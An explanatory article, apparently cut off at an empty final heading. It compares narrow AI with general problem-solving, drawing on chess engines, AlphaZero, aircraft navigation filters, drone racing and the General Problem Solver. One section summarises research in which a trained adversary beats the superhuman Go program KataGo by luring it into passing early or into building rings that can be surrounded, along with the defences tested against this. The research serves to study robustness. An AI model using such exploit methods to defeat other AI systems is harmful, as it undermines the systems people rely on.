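# Improving problem-solving ability in general, compared with narrow AI systems that already outperform people

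## What is the difference between excelling at one task and being good at solving problems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence. For decades, its best-known successes were machines that each did one such thing, such as playing chess, reading handwriting or keeping an aircraft on course. Improving problem-solving ability in general would instead mean building a system that gets better at many kinds of problems, including kinds its builders never had in mind.

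*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the two goals, excelling at particular tasks and solving unfamiliar problems, to two founders of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them. John McCarthy, in a later author's paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. A machine can meet Minsky's definition one task at a time without getting any closer to meeting McCarthy's.

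A chess engine, a program that picks chess moves, would beat an experienced water-treatment engineer at chess every time. But it could not begin to work out why a pump at her plant shuts down every few nights although each of its parts tests sound, because its only input is a board position and its only output is a legal move. The engineer has not seen this fault before either, but she can ask what else happens at night, compare the shutdown times with the plant's power records, swap one component to rule it out, and recall a compressor that once misbehaved in a similar way. She may still fail, but unlike the engine, she has some way to proceed when a problem is new.

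### Tasks, skills and general ability

A *task* is a kind of problem with its own inputs, allowed actions and measure of success, such as winning at chess. *Skill* is how well a system currently performs a given task. A *narrow system*, or narrow AI, performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well. A standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that a self-driving car cannot make a legal move when a chessboard is held in front of its camera, and that even the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

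How well a system performs a task and how wide a range of tasks it can attempt are separate measurements. *Superhuman* means better than the best people at a particular task, and implies nothing about any other task. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the science journalist George Musser compares the calculator with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything a user typed.

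*General problem-solving ability* is the ability to solve, or learn to solve, a wide range of problems, including ones the system was not built for. The last condition matters most. Suppose a company put a chess program, a route planner and a restaurant guide into one car. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* argues that combining narrow systems like this never produces general intelligence, because intelligence depends on how abilities work together, not on how many there are. "Never" is too strong, since a large enough bundle with well-connected parts might solve problems its makers did not expect it to. But the pump example supports the main point. Nobody had listed the pump's fault, so a bundle built from a list of known problems would have no part designed to handle it.

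People misjudge what skill at chess shows because, in humans, it goes with a general ability to solve problems. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a broader capacity to learn, and could have used the same capacity to learn much else. A program can reach the same strength if its designers do the learning and write the result into code. In that case, the intelligence that produced the skill was the designers'. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

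General ability comes in degrees, and every real system that pursues goals falls somewhere between having none and having all of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that even the simplest system that uses information to pursue a goal will succeed in some environments, and that no finite system could succeed at every goal in every environment. People, for example, cannot navigate by electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

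Chollet describes some of the levels of generalization. At the lowest level, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible game does not generalize at all, because no game can be new to it. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs outside its training set generalizes locally, within one known task. A robot that could make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it had never seen would generalize broadly, across a whole domain of activity. The highest level is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and the engineer at the pump is at least partway there.

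*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) refers to a scale of generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that generality comes in degrees but reject a single scale, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them all into one number. Their objection matters little in lopsided comparisons, since a person is more general than Deep Blue on almost any weighting, but it matters more when two systems can each do many things that the other cannot. Researchers, including Chollet, have still proposed formal measures, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

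### How machines come to solve problems

Search is the oldest of the techniques relevant here. A program lists its possible actions, works out the situation each would lead to, and repeats this from each new situation until it finds a path to the goal or runs out of time. In a game, it must also allow for an opponent. Suppose one move allows replies worth +3 or −5 to the program, and another allows replies worth +1 or 0. A sensible opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the first move is worth −5 and the second 0, and the program plays the second. Tic-tac-toe has at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders of play, few enough to check them all. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means checking some 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play, and looking eight ahead means checking over 650 billion. Chess programs therefore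 stop early, estimate who stands better at that point, and skip branches that cannot change the choice. The same method finds a route across a town or a sequence of steps for a factory robot, but someone must first define what counts as a situation, an action and a goal.

In machine learning, programmers write a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and use examples to set them instead of writing out the whole rule themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *Machine Smart* gives the example of credit card fraud, where people label past cases as fraudulent or honest. A very simple fraud detector might compute a score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the size of the payment, *x*₂ is its distance from the cardholder's home, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. The training program compares the score with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves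 to the next case. Modern systems have billions of weights, arranged in layers as a neural network, but the cycle of guess, error and adjustment is the same. The developers then test the system on cases they held back from training, because a system that had only stored its examples would be useless on new payments.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning for situations in which nobody can supply the right answer to each step. The system acts and occasionally receives a number, called the reward, that reflects how well it is doing. Training changes the weights so that actions that tended to precede high rewards become more likely. A program learning a board game might play against itself many thousands of times, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no rewards during the game. Most of the difficulty comes from having only this final result, because a game may last a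 hundred moves and the result alone doesn't show which of them helped. It takes many games to distinguish good moves from lucky ones. The approach works best where trials are easy to run and success is easy to score, as in games but not at the water plant.

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word (in practice, often a piece of a word) in a passage of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. To produce text, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the passage, and repeats. Predicting text is a single task, like playing chess, but doing it well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, as Musser explains, because the next word in a chemistry textbook depends on chemistry. Developers usually train the model further, with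 graded answers and reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions. A *general-purpose model* is a large model of this sort, trained on broad data, that people use for many tasks without rebuilding it for each.

### What "general" can describe

People use "general" to describe trained systems, learners and methods, and they often switch between these uses when arguing about AI.

A trained system is general if it can perform many tasks without further training. A large language model, for example, can draft a letter, translate it and find a mistake in computer code, all with the same weights. Performing many tasks doesn't show how the system came to have that range, or whether it could extend it to tasks unlike anything in its training data.

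A learner is general if it picks up new tasks quickly, from little experience. People are still the clearest example. An adult who has never seen the board game Go can learn the rules in an afternoon and play sensible, if weak, games the same evening. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that we should look for how much something learns, not how much it knows. The page describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the route to each shop she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes. But when a road closes or a friend moves house, Beth can work out a new route, and her knowledge would even help her lay out the streets of another town.

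A method is general if people can run it again on a different task and get a good specialist each time. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, came from such a method. If Anyone Builds It recounts that a variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break records in chess and that the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games, whereas the chess program Deep Blue could not even play checkers. But the developers had to train a new system for each game, so every system stayed narrow even though the method had become more general.

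Training on a single, specific task can also produce systems with a very wide range of abilities, as next-word prediction does. But wide range doesn't guarantee quick learning. A bright ten-year-old can do far fewer things than a language model but may need far fewer examples to learn a new one.

People disagree about whether today's models have general intelligence partly because the term can refer either to the range of things a trained system can do or to how efficiently a system learns. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that the models have it, because the set of things one can ask of them has become open-ended. Joscha Bach, a researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, tells him that they don't, because a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire Internet first. Both could be right, since Agüera y Arcas is talking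 about range and Bach about efficiency.

### The claim that AI was narrow

In a 1991 interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil spoke of systems that could emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain", such as chess or the diagnosis of a limited set of illnesses. In his best-known statement on the subject, Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *The Singularity Is Near*, "We are well into the era of 'narrow AI.'" He meant AI that performs a specific function that once took human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". The book's "Narrow AI Sampler" includes examples from space exploration, medicine, finance and sports. In a radio interview that Daily Kos quotes, he spoke of hundreds of examples, including software that flies and lands airplanes.

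Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, took a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he wrote that calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess, but "machine cognition is currently vastly narrower than human cognition". He added that the most advanced AI system of the day fell far below people on any reasonable measure of general intellectual ability. Together, the two books support the claim that only specialized machines had matched or passed people at the time. Neither author thought this limit was permanent. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as engineers combined methods, and Bostrom was already asking how quickly machines would overtake people in general intelligence.

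The description held up for some years. In 2019 Chollet could still write that living things were the only known systems able to handle a wide range of entirely new tasks. General-purpose models have since called that claim into question. By 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig were arguing that artificial general intelligence had already arrived, citing language models that did things nobody had directly trained them to do.

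## How do chess engines and flight navigation systems outdo people, and where do they stop?

Kurzweil's examples of narrow AI included chess programs and software that flies and lands airplanes. A chess engine now beats any human player by comparing huge numbers of possible continuations. A modern navigation system merges several imperfect measurements into an estimate of an aircraft's position that is more accurate than any single measurement or a human navigator's estimate.

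### How an engine searches

*Minimax* is the kind of game search described earlier, in which a program assumes its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. The sequences of moves it examines form a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move as a branch.

Suppose the engine has two moves, A and B, and looks no further than the opponent's reply. Move A allows replies worth 3 and 5 to the engine. The opponent will choose the 3, so A is worth 3. The engine then turns to B, and the first reply it examines is worth 2. Since the opponent can choose that reply, B is worth at most 2, whatever the other replies are worth. B may allow thirty of them, but the engine can skip them all and play A.

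This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*, after the two numbers the engine keeps as it searches the tree. Alpha is the best score the engine has already secured, and beta is the lowest score the opponent can already hold it to. When a line's score can no longer fall between the two, the engine drops that line. The move it chooses is always as good as the one a full minimax search would find.

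The amount of work this saves depends on the order in which the engine looks at moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to check every reply to B and then both replies to A. With perfect ordering and 30 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead means scoring about 1.6 million final positions instead of 650 billion. No engine orders its moves perfectly, since it would need to know the best move in advance, but a few rules of thumb get close enough to be very useful. For example, engines try promising captures early and use a quick, shallow search to sort the moves for a deeper one.

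### How an engine judges a position

The engine scores each position where its search stops. For decades, people wrote the formula for that score by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free engine that many volunteers develop. Stockfish checked a long list of features, including each side's pieces, how freely they could move, how the pawns were arranged and how safe the king was. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results.

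A toy version might count a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3, and each square a piece can move to as 0.05. A side that has won a knight for two pawns and has eight more squares available than its opponent then scores 3 − 2 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.4. The formula would be badly wrong during an exchange of pieces, when one side is a queen ahead only because the other has not yet recaptured. Engines therefore play out pending captures before applying it.

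Deep Blue had much the same design. Grandmasters helped develop its features, and IBM built special hardware to speed up its search. Engines like these also had a book of good opening moves and tables of perfect moves for positions with only a few pieces left. Much of their chess knowledge therefore came from people or from calculations that people had set up beforehand.

Stockfish's developers have since replaced the handwritten formula with a small neural network. The network first appeared in version 12, which was about 130 rating points stronger than version 11, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. It is quick because one chess move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can adjust the totals from the previous position instead of recalculating them. The developers removed the handwritten formula entirely in version 16.1.

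Speed still matters a great deal. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. That speed would make even a modest method of evaluating positions powerful, and Stockfish's method is now better than that.

### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and learned by playing against itself. It combines a larger neural network with a different kind of search.

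The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a value *v* between −1 and +1, which estimates the result of the game. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the program has rarely tried. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average score of every move that led there. The moves tried in the most simulations are usually the best.

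After each game, the training program adjusts the network's weights, which Silver and colleagues write as θ, to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the final result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), **p** is the network's list of move probabilities, and **π** is the share of the search that each move received. If the network valued a position at 0.6 and the program went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, a large error. The second term is large when the network gave a low probability to a move that received a large share of the search. The last term penalizes very large weights.

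The second term lets the program improve itself. Because the search looks ahead, the moves it favors are usually better than the ones the network first suggests. Training the network to match the search improves its suggestions, which then help the search find even better moves.

AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to generate 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, and overtook Stockfish after four. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while searching about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Some chess programmers objected to the conditions, which included a fixed minute per move and little memory for Stockfish. Their objections are a reason to distrust the exact margin, but nobody had previously come near the top of computer chess by training a program this way.

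The two approaches have since partly merged. Stockfish's developers trained the networks in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a slower network from Leela, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero.

### How far ahead are the engines?

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the expected score per game is

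*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points predicts about 0.76, and a lead of 800 predicts 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%. After a game, the winner takes points from the loser, and the size of the transfer depends on the gap between them.

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, according to FIDE, the international chess federation. Guinness World Records dates it to May 2014. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, a site that tests engines, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905. The difference of 1,023 points corresponds to an expected score of 99.7% for the engine.

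That calculation isn't sound, because a rating describes a player's results against others in the same pool, and the engines on Pohl's list play each other, not Carlsen. Pohl also fixed Stockfish 19's rating at 3905 rather than measuring it, and rated the other engines relative to it. He calls his units "Celo" so that nobody mistakes them for human ratings.

A chess engine's rating depends heavily on the pool of opponents it is measured against. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), from the testing group CCRL, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another. These ratings can't be compared directly, because the gap between them would imply that Stockfish 18 should score 82% against itself.

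Chess engines are far stronger than people. They have improved enormously since Deep Blue's victory, and Stockfish's developers say that it now beats any human even on old or cheap hardware. In their tests, version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points on version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it. The rating gap between the best engine and the best person is much less certain, because they rarely play each other on equal terms.

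### What happens when the game changes?

AlphaZero learned without human games, but people designed much of its setup. They wrote a program that applied the rules exactly, so the search always had the correct legal moves and could detect the end of a game. They scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and designed the format in which the network received a position and returned a move.

For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 grids, each the size of the board. One grid marks a player's knights, for example, and another marks whether castling is still legal. The network's output covers 4,672 conceivable moves. Go needs only 17 grids and 362 moves. Shogi, or Japanese chess, needs 362 grids and 11,259 moves because the board is larger and players can return captured pieces to play, so a shogi position does not fit into the chess network.

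DeepMind therefore trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and a copy trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, did not need the rules for its search, but people still had to train it on each game.

Chess engines can handle some rule changes well. In Fischer Random chess, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, which makes memorized openings useless. Stockfish still plays it extremely well because the pieces move in the usual way, the aim is still checkmate, and the developers have added support for the variant and test the engine on it.

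If the aim of a chess game changed to being the first to lose everything except the king, a club player would start giving pieces away on the next move, perhaps clumsily. Stockfish would keep defending its pieces, because it has no input for changing its aim. Programmers could change the engine, and they have made a version called Fairy-Stockfish that plays many chess variants. But they would have to understand the new game and work out the changes themselves.

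Broad ability does not guarantee skill at chess. General-purpose language models can discuss the rules of almost any game, but *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested such models on chess and found persistent weaknesses, including on basic rules.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

An engine can also fail without any change to the rules. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free Go program that trains by self-play much as AlphaZero did, plays far better than any human professional.

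In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed version of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. When choosing a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict the reply. It had no access to the network's weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

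The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game when the scoring rules favored the adversary. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers closed this loophole with a handwritten rule and trained again.

The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate fell sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it stronger than the best human players, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

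The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Elo ratings cannot describe this. A score of 97.3% against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's, but the adversary loses to people whom KataGo would easily beat. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its trick without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start.

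KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. In one test, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the improved program. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, still using a ring but in a slightly different form.

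Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, looked for a better defense and tested three.

| Defense | Best new adversary's win rate, with the defender examining 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Training on handpicked examples of the trick (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the transformer | 78% |

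Each defense made attacks harder, and a program usually needed little computing power to learn to stop a particular attack. But the researchers could always train a new adversary that got through, often with much less computing power than the defense had required. Most of the new attacks used rings again. A person would find these variations minor and no harder to handle than the original.

KataGo's developer had suspected that the weakness came from the original network design, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighboring patches and might miss a large ring. Switching to a transformer didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is now a likely cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

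KataGo is still strong in normal play, and professionals and enthusiasts had used it for years without anyone exploiting the flaw. But the flaw shows that a program can be superhuman against its usual opponents and still lack an idea that a beginner can learn in a few minutes, in this case that a ring of stones can be surrounded like any other group.

### How an aircraft keeps track of its position

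An airliner estimates its position in at least two ways. Its inertial system starts from a known position, measures acceleration and rotation, and adds up their effects over time. It responds instantly and needs no outside signal, but small errors accumulate. An uncorrected error of 0.0001 meters per second squared in measured acceleration puts the estimate 18 meters off after ten minutes, and further off after that. Satellite positioning does not drift, but each reading has some error and the signal can disappear.

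The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, combines the two. Suppose the inertial system puts the aircraft at 0 meters along its route, with a standard deviation of 30 meters. The standard deviation is the typical size of the error, and about two-thirds of errors are smaller than it. A satellite reading puts the aircraft at 40 meters, with a standard deviation of 10. The filter gives the satellite reading the weight

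*K* = 30² / (30² + 10²) = 900/1,000 = 0.9

and moves the estimate nine-tenths of the way toward it, to 0 + 0.9 × 40 = 36 meters. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, falls to (1 − 0.9) × 900 = 90, so the new standard deviation is about 9.5 meters. The combined estimate is slightly better than the satellite reading alone, because even a poor second opinion adds some information.

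The filter then repeats the process. Suppose the aircraft flies for another second and the inertial system registers 200 meters of movement. The filter predicts a position of 236 meters and raises the variance a little, perhaps to 100, because the movement measurement has errors too. If the next satellite reading is 250 meters, again with a standard deviation of 10, its variance is also 100, so the filter weights the prediction and the reading equally and the new estimate is 243 meters. A real filter uses matrices instead of single numbers to track speed, direction and the sensors' own errors together, but each cycle has the same two steps of prediction and correction.

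No other way of weighting the measurements does better on average if certain assumptions hold, mainly that the errors are as large as the engineers said, that they are independent of each other, and that the equations of motion are right. A human navigator taking star sightings from a cockpit could expect to be off by miles, and could not repeat the calculation many times a second.

The assumptions also limit the filter. If someone transmits a false satellite signal that puts the aircraft five kilometers away, the formula still gives that signal a weight of 0.9. Engineers therefore add a check. In the example above, the two sources should normally disagree by about 32 meters (the square root of 900 + 100), so the system can reject a reading that differs by thousands. A false signal that drifts away slowly is harder to catch, because each new reading looks plausible. A pilot might notice that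 the coastline is in the wrong place, but the filter can't use that information unless an engineer adds an input for it.

### From navigation to automatic landing

The flight management computer receives position estimates and stores the route, a database of airports and waypoints, and a model of how the aircraft performs. It works out where to turn, how fast to fly and when to start descending, and sends instructions to the autopilot. A pilot's rule of thumb is to allow about three nautical miles for each 1,000 feet of descent, so going from 35,000 feet to 5,000 takes about 90 nautical miles. The computer calculates this distance using the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds, and updates it during the flight.

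A flight computer can also choose the cheapest speed once the airline enters a cost index, which expresses the cost of time relative to the cost of fuel. If flying faster would save 7.5 minutes but burn an extra 200 kilograms of fuel, it is worthwhile only if the airline values a minute at more than about 27 kilograms of fuel. The computer is much better than a pilot at finding the best speed for a given index, but it can't judge whether the index is sensible on a day when forty passengers may miss the last connection of the evening.

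In 1965, a British Trident airliner touched down automatically with passengers aboard. In an automatic landing, the aircraft usually uses radio beams from the ground to measure how far it is to the left or right of the runway's center line and how far above or below the proper path. Near the ground, a radio altimeter measures height, and the autopilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown. Suitably equipped aircraft can land this way in fog too thick for pilots to land safely by hand. But the airport needs the right equipment, the crew has to set up and monitor the approach, and manufacturers often approve automatic landings only in lighter crosswinds than pilots can handle.

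Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, went further with Autoland, a system intended mainly for small aircraft whose pilot has become incapacitated. It selects an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, then flies there, makes radio announcements, lands and stops. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that it was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, on a Super King Air 200 that had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. King Air Magazine quotes Garmin confirming that this was the first use.

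This was not quite the situation Garmin had designed the system for, because the two pilots were conscious. According to Flying, the system activated automatically, and the pilots left it on and monitored it because conditions were complicated. It landed the aircraft safely near Denver with no injuries. This is good evidence that the system can handle a real emergency of this kind, although the pilots were ready to take over if it made a mistake, and one landing is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

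Engineers wrote most of this aviation software by hand, and it does not learn from flying. Some people would not call it AI, though Kurzweil did. The label makes little difference to an explanation of how narrow systems work, because an autopilot and a handwritten chess evaluation both depend on experts who understood the problem well enough to write the solution down.

### When the airspeed readings failed

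On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The flight computers compared several measurements so they could ignore a single faulty one, but more than one went wrong at the same time, and the autopilot disconnected.

According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. In that time, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until its wings no longer produced enough lift, a condition called a stall. The flight controls would normally have prevented this, but without reliable airspeed data they had switched to a simpler mode that lacked the protection. The crew did not recognize the stall. A little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected,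 the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The autopilot disconnected by design. If it had kept acting on false airspeeds, it could have caused an accident by itself, so the designers relied on the crew to take over whenever the measurements stopped making sense. Other useful information was still available, including the aircraft's pitch, engine power and ground speed. Pilots have a procedure for this situation that the autopilot lacked. They set a known combination of pitch and power and keep the aircraft steady while they work out which instruments to trust.

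The stall warning shows a similar limit. The computers discarded the sensor readings behind it whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. This rule made sense for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground, but the designers had not planned for an airliner to fly that slowly. Flight 447 stalled so badly that its measured airspeed fell below 60 knots in the air, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose and the warning came back.

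When something unexpected happens, people can attempt a problem that the automation has stopped handling, but they sometimes fail. This crew had the information to save the aircraft but did not manage to use it when they faced a confusing problem at night without warning. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising height and flown on safely.

### A learned system in the air

Drone racing is a rare case of a learned system outperforming experts in physical flight. Pilots fly small drones through gates at high speed, watching through an onboard camera. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2023 by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel, describes a drone called Swift.

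Swift uses a camera and motion sensors to estimate its own movement. A neural network finds the gates in the camera image, and a Kalman filter corrects the estimate by comparing them with their known positions on the map. A second network turns the corrected estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. This network was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in view, and a penalty for crashing. The simulator did not fully match reality, so the researchers recorded real flights, measured the differences, added them to the simulator and trained the network further.

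Swift raced three human champions who had practiced on the course for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. Its lead over humans is narrower than Stockfish's. Airflow is harder to predict than a chessboard, and the simulator and camera are both imperfect. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single forward-facing camera beat human pilots, including former league champions, at an event in Abu Dhabi.

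Kaufmann and colleagues note that a human pilot whose drone hits a gate will carry on if it can still fly, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. They add that people cope better with changes in how the course looks, such as different lighting, which could cause errors in Swift's gate detector. The researchers could train Swift to handle both problems, but they would have to notice each one and add it to the training.

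### What people settled in advance

Learning reduced how much people had to specify. Grandmasters helped craft Deep Blue's evaluation, whereas AlphaZero learned its own, and Swift learned to take corners without being told how. In every case, though, people had already chosen the problem, the system's inputs and the measure of success. AlphaZero had the rules, the grids and the final score. The flight management computer had its database, its sensors and a cost index. Swift had a map of the gates and a reward for reaching them.

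That preparation helps make these systems so good. A program with an exact measure of its performance can improve through millions of attempts, and engineers who know exactly what a sensor measures can work out how far to trust it. Nobody has done that preparation for the water-treatment engineer with the failing pump. Before she could use a search or a filter, she would have to decide which readings might matter, which changes are safe to try on a working plant, and how many nights without trouble would show that the pump was fixed.

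## Why were narrow systems the only successes for so long?

In the 1950s, some researchers hoped to write a single program that could take on almost any problem. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made the best-known attempt in 1957 with the General Problem Solver (GPS). According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, GPS set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade. But it never matched an expert at a practical task, and the machines that did over the following decades were specialized.

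### How the General Problem Solver worked

GPS kept its problem-solving procedure separate from its information about any particular problem, so that people could reuse the procedure for other problems. Users described each problem in terms of *states*, the arrangements the problem can be in, and *operators*, the actions that change one state into another. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) explains both terms with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

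GPS used a method called *means-ends analysis*, which repeats four steps:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look up an operator that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the rules allow the operator now, apply it and return to step 1.
4. If something blocks it, make clearing the obstacle a new goal (a *subgoal*) and begin again at step 1 for that goal.

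Suppose three discs start on peg A and must end up on peg C. The most important difference between the start and the goal is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move to C while the other two discs are on top of it, so GPS sets the subgoal of getting both of them to B. The medium disc has to reach B before the small one, but the small disc is on top of it, so GPS sets another subgoal of moving the small disc to C. Nothing blocks that move. GPS makes it and then works back through the goals it had postponed.

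| Move | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disc from A to C | Free the medium disc |
| 2. Medium disc from A to B | Free the large disc |
| 3. Small disc from C to B | Clear peg C |
| 4. Large disc from A to C | Put the large disc in place |
| 5. Small disc from B to A | Free the medium disc |
| 6. Medium disc from B to C | Put the medium disc in place |
| 7. Small disc from A to C | Put the small disc in place |

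Pressbooks' *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* breaks the puzzle into the same subgoals and also solves it in seven moves. With *n* discs, the puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Means-ends analysis can also solve an equation such as 5*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 15. The goal is an equation with *x* alone on the left and a number on the right. One difference from the goal is the 2*x* on the right, and subtracting 2*x* from both sides removes it, leaving 3*x* + 3 = 15. Subtracting 3 and then dividing by 3 removes the other two differences and gives *x* = 4. The method is the same as before, and only the states, operators and differences have changed. In a 1969 book, George Ernst and Newell described a version of GPS that worked on eleven kinds of problem, including calculus and parsing simple sentences. That was a wide range for the time, but the problems were small.

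### Why it did not scale

People had to do a lot of work before the General Problem Solver (GPS) could start. For the Tower of Hanoi, someone had to decide that only the positions of the discs mattered and that GPS should fix the large disc's position first. If GPS had started with the small disc, it would have moved that disc straight to the target peg, where it would have blocked the others.

For a messier problem, such as a failing pump, most of the work would be defining the possible states, the moves and a test for success. Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that when people apply AI to such problems, they have usually done this work themselves by simplifying the problem. The computer then solves the simplified version, but its solution may not settle the original problem.

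The other obstacle was the number of possibilities. If a program has 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible paths. A computer that checked a billion paths a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster would need about three years, but adding three steps to the problem would bring the time back to 3,000 years. This growth in the number of paths is called the *combinatorial explosion*. Means-ends analysis helps by ruling out actions that don't reduce a difference, but in most real problems it still leaves many to try.

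Knowledge of the problem helps far more than speed. If a rule of thumb could cut the 10 choices at each step to the 2 best, only about a million paths would remain, and the same computer could check them in a thousandth of a second. But a rule that picks good chess moves doesn't help choose a drug, so a program that relies on such rules tends to work well on only one kind of problem. Newell spent much of his later career trying to overcome the limits of these early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), and his work led to Soar, a more general system.

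### What Simon and Newell predicted

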